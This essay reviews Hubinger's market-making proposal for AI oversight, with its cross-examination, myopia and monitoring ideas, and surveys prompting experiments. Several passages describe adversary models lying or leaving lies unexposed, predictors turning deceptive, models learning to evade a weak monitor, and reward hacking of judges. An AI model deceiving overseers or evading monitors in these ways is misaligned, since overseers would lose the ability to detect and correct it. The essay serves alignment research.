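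MONA also tests a weaker claim than the one Hubinger needs. It removes the reward for planning ahead, but it can't guarantee that a model won't plan ahead anyway. It also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that looks up the expected answers to its tests, and in market making, it could put a persuasive lie into a single argument.

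### Questioning a saved copy

Hubinger's defence against lies is cross-examination, which he had earlier proposed for debate. In the bridge example, it would work like this:

1. The developers save a copy of the adversary with every argument, so that later rounds can question the copy and inspect its internal workings.
2. The adversary invents an inspection that found badly corroded girders. The prediction falls from 0.60 to 0.20, and the adversary earns 0.40.
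3. In the next round, the adversary asks the saved copy who carried out the inspection and when. It gets contradictory answers, or finds signs inside the copy that it knew the claim was false, and reports this as its next argument.
4. The judge would now disregard the inspection, so the prediction returns to 0.60 and the adversary earns another 0.40.

Over many runs, the predictor should learn that such lies get exposed. Its prediction would then stay at 0.60 when it reads about the inspection, so the lie would bring no reward.

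The saved copy matters because training keeps changing the adversary, and the copy preserves the internal state in which it wrote the argument. Developers can restore the copy and ask it the same question repeatedly in different words, without giving it the chance to prepare a better story that a person caught in a lie would have. Hubinger also hoped to use this against Shah's adversary that pretends to have drawn two large numbers at random, by asking the copy in the next round how it had chosen them.

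Cross-examination can catch only claims the adversary knows are false. If the adversary believes the corrosion is real, its copy will answer consistently and show no sign of deceit. A misleading selection of true facts may also go undetected, unless the judge asks what the adversary left out.

The method also relies on the adversary exposing its own earlier lies. A myopic adversary has good reason to do this, because exposing a lie earns the most reward in the current round and its earlier statements don't affect that reward. But an adversary might have a goal outside the training that depended on the judge believing the bridge is unsafe. It would have that goal in every round, so it could forgo the reward and leave its lie unchallenged. Training would discourage this, but the developers might never discover the lie.

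If lies no longer change the prediction, the adversary also stops earning rewards for exposing them. It may then lose the ability to expose them, as Irving and colleagues feared might happen to debaters, unless the developers keep some older, dishonest adversaries in the training.

### A judge who looks for planning

Cross-examination restrains the adversary, but the developers discard the adversary after training and keep the predictor. Hubinger recognised that cross-examination does nothing to stop the predictor from becoming deceptive, so he adds an oversight term to each model's loss.

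During training, the judge examines a model with inspection tools and estimates whether it is planning beyond the present step. If the judge thinks it is, the model's loss goes up. The idea comes from relaxed adversarial training, an earlier proposal by Hubinger in which an overseer inspects a model's internals for signs that it would behave unacceptably in some situation, without having to produce that situation.

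Few people could interpret a large network's internal activity unaided, so the predictor helps the judge. The judge might ask what a pattern of activity does, and the predictor would forecast what the judge would conclude after hearing every argument about it. This requires training the predictor on many such questions, each of which needs its own human judgements.

In market making, the predictor oversees the adversary as a separate model. Hubinger considers this an improvement on debate, where the debaters check only each other. But developers could add an overseer to debate as well, and market making requires them to train two models safely instead of one.

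Checking the predictor is circular, because the judge relies on the predictor's help to decide whether the predictor is trustworthy. Hubinger hopes the checks will begin early, while the predictor is still harmless. An honest predictor would help the judge notice the first signs of planning, training would remove them, and the slightly more capable predictor that results would be honest enough to help with the next check.

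This resembles the inductive proofs for lists of numbers, with training stages in place of shorter lists, and it has the same weakness. If the judge misses the planning at one stage, all later checks rely on help from a model that may have a reason to hide it. The adversary provides some protection, since it can earn a reward by showing that the predictor's self-assessment is wrong, but the adversary's arguments would have to rely on the same inspection tools.

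A penalty for detected planning can also teach a model to plan in ways that the judge doesn't detect. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which selects for the bacteria that survive. In their loan task, the model used nationality without ever alerting the monitor, but the penalty probably didn't teach it to hide this. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, the results hardly changed, so the model seems to have been disinclined to mention it from the start.

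MONA would not protect against this kind of evasion. Hiding a plan from the judge lowers the loss in the same step, so even perfectly short-sighted training would reward it.

### What the inspection tools can do

Hubinger's proposal needs tools that can detect whether a network is planning ahead. In 2020 he could reasonably hope that researchers would learn to explain networks in full, but at least one team working on this has since moved away from that goal.

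In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, announced that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems. In a talk explaining the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model can tell that it is being tested. In that research, directly adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods.

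Cross-examination could benefit from tools that fall well short of fully explaining the model. A sign that the saved copy internally represented its claim as false is useful evidence, even if such signs are sometimes wrong, because the judge can weigh it with the copy's answers.

The oversight term requires more of the tools. A few missed cases could let a deceptive predictor survive, and the judge has to recognise what a model is planning for, not just that it looks ahead. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models trained only to predict the next word still write coherent paragraphs, so training on single steps does not produce models that think only one step ahead. Developers today would also start from models that already plan long tasks as agents. Planning would therefore be present before market making began, whereas Hubinger imagined catching it as it first appeared.

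## Experiments with language models

Researchers must train a predictor before they can inspect it for hidden planning. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger suggested first testing something simpler, whether training makes the predictor better than the original language model at forecasting what a person will think after reading the relevant arguments. He thought such experiments would be highly valuable. The published experiments do not test this, because they prompt existing models instead of training them.

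### A course project

Cameron Holmes built a small working version of market making for an online AI alignment course. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) uses open-weight language models, which anyone can download, as the predictor and the adversary. The project won the course's prize for scalable oversight.

The project showed that such models can play both roles. But the code had no reinforcement learning step and no backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust a network's parameters to reduce its loss, so neither model learned from a run. Holmes fairly described the work as a toy that falls short of evaluating the proposal.

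### One model in both roles

Gho and colleagues ran the loop on a much larger scale, with 16 models: five from OpenAI, seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four of Meta's Llama 3. Each model played both roles. As the predictor, it gave a claim, its reasoning and a number between 0 and 1. As the adversary, it read that judgement and wrote one sentence to raise or lower the number as far as possible. The predictor then read the adversary's arguments and judged again, and the loop continued for at most ten predictions.

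The questions came from five test sets. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 about everyday knowledge. Scruples contains moral dilemmas from online advice forums. The last two sets come from a collection called ETHICS, one on basic moral intuitions (Commonsense) and one on fairness (Justice). The result for each model is the accuracy of its last judgement minus the accuracy of its first, in percentage points:

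| Test set | GPT average | Qwen3 average | Llama 3 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS Commonsense | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS Justice | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

The paper reports an average of −1.0 for the GPT models on ETHICS Justice, but this excludes GPT-4.1 nano. The average across all five models is −0.3.

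The results vary widely around the averages. Qwen 14B gained 20.1 points on ETHICS Justice, while GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B each lost accuracy on four of the five test sets. Llama's average gain on TruthfulQA comes mostly from the 70-billion-parameter model, which gained 17.0 points, while the other three Llama models gained 1.0 on average. Across the Qwen models and test sets, accuracy rose in 33 of 35 cases. For the other two families, it rose in 25 cases and fell in 20, which is not much better than chance.

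Gho and colleagues think that medium-sized models benefit most, because small ones can't make use of the arguments and large ones have little left to correct. The Qwen results roughly fit this explanation. Averaged over the five sets, the gain rises from almost nothing at 0.6 billion parameters to 14.0 points at 8 billion, then falls to 4.0 at 32 billion and rises to 6.5 at 235 billion. But the largest Llama model gained the most and the 8-billion-parameter one got slightly worse, which doesn't fit. The results table lists only the gains, not the starting accuracies, so readers can't check how much room the large models had to improve.

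### What the gains measure

No judge took part in these experiments. The researchers asked the predictor for its own view, such as whether it was wrong of someone to use dishwashing liquid on the dishes, and compared its answer with an answer key. The experiments therefore measured whether a few one-sentence arguments make a model's own answers more accurate, not whether a model can forecast somebody else's final belief.

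This is still worth knowing, because there would be little point in training a model to predict the effect of such arguments if they usually made answers worse. The Qwen results are encouraging, and the others are close to neutral.

However, a fully trained predictor would have a gain of zero, because its first forecast would already account for the arguments and its last would be no better. Market making is therefore not meant to maximise the gain, and a large gain shows how much an untrained model could still learn from training. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) makes a similar point about debate, where the theory predicts accurate supervision only once the debaters have converged in training. It treats experiments with prompted models as a proxy for debate after such training.

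Gho and colleagues also instructed the adversary not to make up information, an instruction Hubinger's adversary would not have. They acknowledge that they assumed good faith and did not explore deceptive behaviour.

Even the narrower finding needs a control. The gains are measured against the model's first answer, so they might come mostly from answering several times rather than from what the adversary wrote. Gho and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 did well because its developers trained it heavily in step-by-step reasoning, but a model with that training might improve whenever it gets another chance to think. The researchers could have checked this by asking the same models to reconsider the same number of times with no argument or an irrelevant one.

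*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by mostly the same researchers, includes such a control, though not for Qwen3. A single model revised its own answers over three rounds, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.2% on TruthfulQA and by 12.4 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. Since revision doesn't help every model, it is somewhat less likely that Qwen3 improved only because it was asked again. But the later paper's main model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the Llama 8B model in the earlier experiments had gained almost nothing from the arguments.

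### The comparison with debate

Gho and colleagues also report that market making was consistently more accurate than debate, by up to 8%. They give no table of debate results, and they don't describe the debate prompts, the number of rounds or who judged. They also make a weaker claim in their conclusion than in their discussion, writing that market making was equal or better in "combined accuracy" and that debate sometimes produced larger gains.

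If debate gained more accuracy than market making in some configuration and still finished lower, it must have started lower. The difference in final accuracy would then come from the starting points rather than the merits of either method. Without the underlying figures, the comparison can't be used as evidence for market making.

The paper also credits Hubinger's 2020 proposal to Holmes. Its reference gives Holmes's name with the title and link of Hubinger's post, and the paper cites the same entry for Holmes's toy implementation. A reader who relied on it would think Holmes had both proposed the scheme and built it.

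### When the traders make the same mistakes

Begin and colleagues tested trading rather than arguments. They gave ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B $100 each to bet on 50 TruthfulQA questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The copies traded in random order for three rounds per question, through an automated market maker of the kind Hanson designed. Each copy saw the current price and bet only if its confidence in its answer was higher than that price.

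A market improves on its members when their mistakes differ, because the mistakes then partly cancel out. Here the correlation between two traders' errors was about 0.70, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail on the same questions. For N traders with correlation ρ, the paper estimates the equivalent number of independent forecasters as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With ten traders this gives 10/7.3, or about 1.4. As N grows the figure approaches 1/ρ, also about 1.4, so even a thousand copies would add almost nothing. In the experiments, markets of five to 40 traders were between 66.0% and 69.6% accurate, while one model answering alone scored 70.2%.

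Begin and colleagues emphasise that the ten-trader market, which scored 67.6%, did worse than the single model. That gap is well within the margin of error, and a market of the same kind scored 70.4% elsewhere in the paper, so it is safer to conclude that the nine extra traders did not help.

Much of the correlation seems to come from preference optimisation, the training stage that pushes a model towards answers raters prefer. In the 8-billion-parameter version of one family of open models, the correlation rose from 0.56 before this stage to 0.80 after it. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it rose from 0.47 to 0.75.

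Using different models helps only partly. The correlation between model families was still 0.40, which makes ten traders equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found the same pattern among three different models, each right about 82% of the time. A majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it was right only 82.9% of the time.

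The formula doesn't apply directly to market making, which does not count votes, but shared errors still matter because an adversary that is a copy of the predictor will often miss what the predictor missed. The forecast then settles quickly on the shared mistake, and the record looks the same as when the first answer was right. Rewarding the adversary for moving the forecast might gradually teach it to look for arguments the predictor missed, but prompting alone won't teach it this. Gho and colleagues list the use of one model for both roles as a limitation, and their experiment would be easy to repeat with an adversary from another model family.

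The trading study also compares its market with debate. With nine honest participants and one that tried to mislead the rest, debate was right 74.0% of the time and the market 67.6%. With one honest participant and nine misleading ones, debate's accuracy fell to 44.0% and the market's only to 59.6%. Bad arguments spread through a debate, whereas traders in this market saw only prices. Market making relies on arguments, so it would probably share debate's weakness to misleading participants.

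### A benchmark that could include market making

Sudhir and colleagues list market making among existing proposals but did not run it on their benchmark of oversight methods. They tested debate and three simpler methods on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Their main score compares how strongly the judge believes an agent arguing for the right answer with how strongly it believes one arguing for the wrong answer.

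The average gap, converted to probabilities, was between 0.68 and 0.71 under the different versions of debate. It was 0.61 when the judge read a single argument, and 0.62 when the judge read none and the agent was scored on its agreement with the judge. When the judge could question a lone advocate, the gap fell to less than 0.2, so the conversation seems to have made this judge easier to mislead.

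Market making would need a different version of the score, because its adversary has no fixed side and the predictor is the model used after training. One option is to have the predictor open with the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another, let the adversary respond, and compare the predictor's losses against the judge's final belief. If the wrong opening had the lower loss, training would be rewarding the wrong forecast. This test could be run with little compute by prompting, but like the rest of the benchmark, it would only show which behaviour gets rewarded, not what a model would learn.

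### The missing experiment: coins first

No published experiment appears to have trained a predictor and an adversary against each other. Debate has been tested more. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2024 study in which training debaters against copies of themselves improved the judge's accuracy. It also cites a 2026 study in which training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another 2026 study it cites, debate training reduced cheating compared with ordinary training on a model's ratings.

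The easiest first experiment with market making is Shah's coin example, where the judge estimates how many coins landed heads as the adversary reveals them one at a time. In the 2020 discussion, Shah said he might write some simple code for this to see what happened. A one-line program can replace the human judge by counting each unseen coin as half a head, and two small networks would be enough for the predictor and the adversary. The developers would train the predictor to match the program's final estimate and reward the adversary, which could also stay silent, for each change in the forecast.

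One version should have more rounds than it needs, say ten rounds for five coins. If the opening forecast settles close to the true count, the training can find a truthful answer when the transcript allows one, contrary to what Shah suspected. If the forecast keeps fluctuating, or the adversary keeps earning rewards by sometimes staying silent, Shah was right to worry about convergence, even in an easy case. Developers could then try averaging the predictor over many stages of training. If that also failed, it would be hard to justify paying people to judge real questions.

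Another version should have far more coins than can be revealed, as in the earlier case of 1,000 coins with room to reveal ten. The program's estimate then ends near 500 even if 600 are heads, so a successful predictor should also start near 500. This would confirm that the training works as designed and still gives the wrong answer when the evidence doesn't fit in the space available. An opening forecast of 600 would match the true count but would be a failure of training, because the predictor would be estimating the number of heads instead of the judge's final belief.

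The developers could use the same code to test the case for short-sighted training. They would repeat both versions with an adversary that maximises its total reward over a run, then check whether it reveals the coins in a different order and whether the opening forecast gets worse.

### Then questions with hidden answers

If the coin task goes well, the next step is to fine-tune two language models on questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges don't. Long passages that only the models can read would supply thousands of such questions. The 100 claims in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* would make a good final test. They concern developments that few people know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Three rounds of debate raised human judges' accuracy on these claims from 41.3% to 57.6%, which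 leaves room for another method to do better or worse.

People should give at least the final verdicts, because model judges differ in how they react to arguments. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%, although Claude's drop could be due to chance. If training took 2,000 runs and a person needed five minutes to read each transcript, the judging would take about 170 hours.

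The experimenters would compare the trained predictor with the original model, prompted to forecast the same judges. This is the comparison Hubinger asked for. They would also need judges who read nothing, one argument, or a debate of the same length, to find out what the market-making arguments add. Two measurements matter most, both on questions that neither model saw in training:

| Does the opening forecast match the judge's final belief? | Is that belief usually correct? | What the result would show |
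|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The scheme works on questions like these, and users can skip the arguments. |
| Yes | No | The training works, but the arguments mislead people. |
| No | Yes | The arguments help, but the predictor can't anticipate them. Developers would have to keep the adversary and run the loop for every question. |
| No | No | Neither half of the proposal works at this scale. |

The first result could be misleading, because if the judges are nearly always right, a model that ignores them and gives its own best answer will appear to forecast them well. The test set should therefore include questions that people reliably get wrong even after hearing both sides, since a predictor that has learned its task will give the same wrong answers.

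## Why little further work followed

Hubinger proposed market making in 2020, and researchers have often listed it among methods of scalable oversight, but few have developed it.

### Mentions and links

In November 2025, the AI Alignment Forum's page *Market making (AI safety technique)* was a stub that listed three posts: Hubinger's original, an analysis by Evan R. Murphy of how interpretability might help solve alignment, and *Learning the smooth prior* (2022) by Irving, Shah and Hubinger.

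An online copy of *AI safety via market making* lists 35 posts and comments that link to it. Twenty-three date from 2020 to 2022 and 12 from later years, the latest from August 2026. Some are the same text posted on two websites, and many are newsletters, job advertisements, exercises or overviews of the field that include market making as one item among many.

Academic papers give market making little space. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* describes it in one bullet point as a "derivative of debate", and Elasky and colleagues mention it in a clause. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) includes it in a list of proposals, but the earlier experiments the paper describes are all on debate. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) has a short subsection on market making, which repeats the claim that a stable answer takes account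 of every argument the adversary could present. Shah had disputed this claim three years earlier in the comments on Hubinger's post.

The exceptions are the prompting experiments by Holmes and Gho and colleagues, and the 2026 theoretical work on information markets. None of this work involved training the two models.

### What Hubinger did with the idea

Prosaic alignment means aligning AI systems built with existing machine learning methods. Hubinger (2021), in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, proposed starting with a model capable of useful long-term planning but too short-sighted to have any reason to deceive. For example, its only goal might be to give the answer that HCH would give. It would think about distant consequences when HCH would, but only to work out that answer.

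In the comments, Hubinger wrote that HCH is probably not capable enough, so developers would need a more powerful goal that is still safe to give a short-sighted model. He offered market making as an example but called it "a very tricky one" and perhaps not the best. He suspected that a short-sighted predictor or adversary wouldn't act deceptively but would exploit the human approval signal in unsafe ways. He considered this a serious problem, though less bad than deception.

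His other example was Christiano's imitative generalisation. Developers search for background notes that a person finds plausible and that would have helped the person predict answers that are already known. People then use the notes to answer new questions, and a network learns to imitate their answers. Because the notes could teach people things they didn't know, the network could learn answers that it couldn't learn by imitating unaided people.

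*Learning the smooth prior* examines a difficulty with this method. Notes that held everything a powerful model had learned would be far too long to read, so developers would have to use small excerpts to estimate how plausible a person would find the whole. Irving thought the notes would probably end up being the network's own weights. The problem overlaps with market making because both require predicting a person's considered opinion. But a market-making judge eventually reads the arguments and gives a verdict to train on, whereas nobody could read all of the notes.

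### Debate over the same years

Debate had people and institutions behind it. At OpenAI, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on counterintuitive physics questions, which is how they came across obfuscated arguments. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023), a team from New York University, Cohere and Anthropic recruited 19 people, 12 of them from the university's debate team. The debaters argued about science fiction stories that the judges could see only in short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. With GPT-4 as the debater, the two methods did equally well. Government institutes have since taken an interest in debate. A research agenda from the UK's AISI places it "among the most promising candidates" for scalable oversight and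 doesn't mention market making. The Australian AI Safety Institute collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), with money from the country's industry department.

By 2026 this programme had produced several new protocols, some training experiments and an outline of how debate could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. The outline, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), often relies on research that nobody has done yet. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports progress in preventing models from learning to score well with an automated judge without doing the task properly. Its proposed next steps include making judges harder to exploit and extending debate to important tasks that no program can check. Debate has far more evidence behind it than market making, but it is still unproven on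 those tasks, which most need scalable oversight.

### Weighing the explanations

Hubinger, Shah and Irving do not seem to have explained publicly why work on market making stopped. Hubinger and Shah described several of its drawbacks, but the claim that any of these drawbacks discouraged researchers is an inference.

Shah's objection that training might never converge is the most serious technical one, and nobody has answered it. It would give a theorist good reason to prefer debate, which is at least a zero-sum game. But people have kept working on debate even though, according to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, the existing literature ignores how to ensure that a model learns the right answers. Shah's objection was also easy to test, so if many researchers had wanted to know whether it was right, one of them would probably have written the code.

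Hubinger listed the need to align two models as a disadvantage. But developers have long trained two models for RLHF, one to predict human ratings and another to produce responses that get high ratings, so this probably did little to deter further work.

The effort that human judging takes is a more plausible obstacle, although neither Hubinger nor Shah gave it as a reason for the neglect. The debate sessions run by Michael and colleagues averaged only about 1,000 words, yet the team needed nearly a year to get from pilots to final results. They also point out that judges must not know the answers beforehand, which makes suitable questions hard to find in large numbers. A market-making experiment with people would face the same difficulties. Because debate faces them too, they explain why experiments with human judges are rare better than they explain why nearly all of those experiments studied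 debate.

Market making gives answers without the arguments, a problem that Hubinger acknowledged for yes-or-no questions and that would matter to users. This may have put researchers off, but it is a weak explanation for the neglect because a trained debater can also answer without holding a debate.

The reliance on myopia probably mattered more. Hubinger liked the scheme mainly because it was compatible with myopia, so researchers who didn't think myopia was important would have seen little reason to switch from debate. Those who did think so would have needed a way to confirm that a model was myopic, and nobody had one.

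In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, also objected to Hubinger that myopic models might not exist. He compared the search for them to the fable in which mice agree to put a bell on the cat but have no way to do it. He argued that a system that produces a successful plan with distant effects must have reasoned about those effects, even if each of its parts is short-sighted. Hubinger agreed that the model would have to reason about them, but he called a model myopic if its goal concerned only its own output and not what the output caused. He expected that defining such a goal would be one of the easier steps, and that training a model to have it would be the hardest.

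Hubinger's best-developed definition of myopia, a decision theory called LCDT, fits market making badly. An LCDT agent acts as if it cannot influence other agents. This suits a model that only imitates, but the adversary's task is to change the predictor's output. If the predictor counted as an agent, an LCDT adversary would have no reason to prefer one argument to another. This mismatch made market making an awkward example of the kind of myopia Hubinger was trying to define, though he did not give it as his reason for calling the scheme tricky.

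Market making briefly had a theoretical lead over amplification, which it lost when Hubinger published *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. This was probably a smaller reason for the lack of further work. Shah had already doubted that much about practice could be inferred from the proofs.

Another possible cause is a change in what researchers wanted a model to do. Around 2020, Christiano was warning that when people can't check an answer, a model trained on human feedback might learn to give the answer that looks best to them instead of the one its information supports. Both policies would do equally well in training, and the first might be simpler to learn. One 2021 post that links to Hubinger's proposal has a title beginning *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. Anyone who accepted Christiano's concern would have seen a forecast of human opinion as the wrong target, even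 if people had heard all the arguments first. This explanation is also an inference, but it fits the timing well.

Finally, the scheme lost its main advocate. Market making was the second debate-based proposal that Hubinger had drafted in a short time, and in a footnote he suggested that someone combine the two. By late 2021 he was working on the definition of myopia. He later moved to Anthropic, where he led *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study of whether safety training removes deceptive behaviour deliberately trained into a model. Irving, in contrast, continued to work on debate at OpenAI, DeepMind and then AISI. Market making had an unsolved convergence problem and needed somebody to spend a year or two on it, but nobody took over from Hubinger. The loss of its advocate and its dependence on myopia together seem the most likely explanation for the lack of further work.

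### Parts of the idea in other methods

Michael and colleagues give a more favourable reason not to study market making separately, which is that debate might come to include it. In their debate protocol, judges choose between two answers instead of considering all of them, and debaters try to win at the end instead of moving the judge's belief at each turn. They suggest that these differences from market making "may ultimately be minor". If debaters learn to propose their own answers, debate should reach the same answer as market making. Developers could also train a model to predict, after every turn, how the debate will end, and use its predictions to reward each argument immediately.

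Such a model, known in reinforcement learning as a value function, would do much the same job as the predictor. But the rewards would differ, because each debater has a side. Suppose the three arguments about the bridge came up in a debate between one model arguing that it is safe and another arguing that it isn't, and each debater's reward were the change in the predicted outcome in its favour:

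| Argument | Prediction | Market-making adversary | Debater for "safe" | Debater for "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design weight | 0.60 → 0.85 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Corrosion | 0.85 → 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.55 | +0.55 |
| Half-empty buses | 0.30 → 0.32 | 0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| **Total** | | **0.82** | **−0.28** | **+0.28** |

Each debater's total reward depends only on the first and last predictions, so neither can gain by moving the prediction back and forth. The game is also still zero-sum. Debate could therefore adopt market making's immediate rewards without its incentive to release evidence in pieces. However, the debaters would again plan over the whole exchange, which Hubinger wanted to avoid.

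Michael and colleagues also propose training an AI judge, possibly on the probabilities that human judges give. They worry that the judge might predict those probabilities from its own knowledge and ignore the debate, so the debaters would learn little. In market making, the predictor is supposed to use its own knowledge, because it must forecast the judge's belief before reading any arguments.

The reward model in ordinary RLHF is more distantly related to market making. It also predicts a human judgment, but the raters usually see the answer without counterarguments, so it learns to predict their first impression. Developers then deploy the model trained to score highly on the reward model, whereas market making deploys the predictor itself.

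Critic models do part of what the adversary does in market making. Elasky and colleagues cite work from 2022 and 2024 in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. In their own experiments, a single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points.

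This result makes a long exchange of arguments look less worthwhile, at least for judging code and logic puzzles with models not trained to debate. It came too late to explain the earlier neglect of market making, and Elasky and colleagues did not study whether rebuttals are useful in training. A critic usually only looks for faults, whereas the adversary in market making can argue in either direction. A system with only an answer, a critique and a verdict also has no model that learns to forecast the verdict before the critique appears. In market making, that forecast would let the user skip the arguments.
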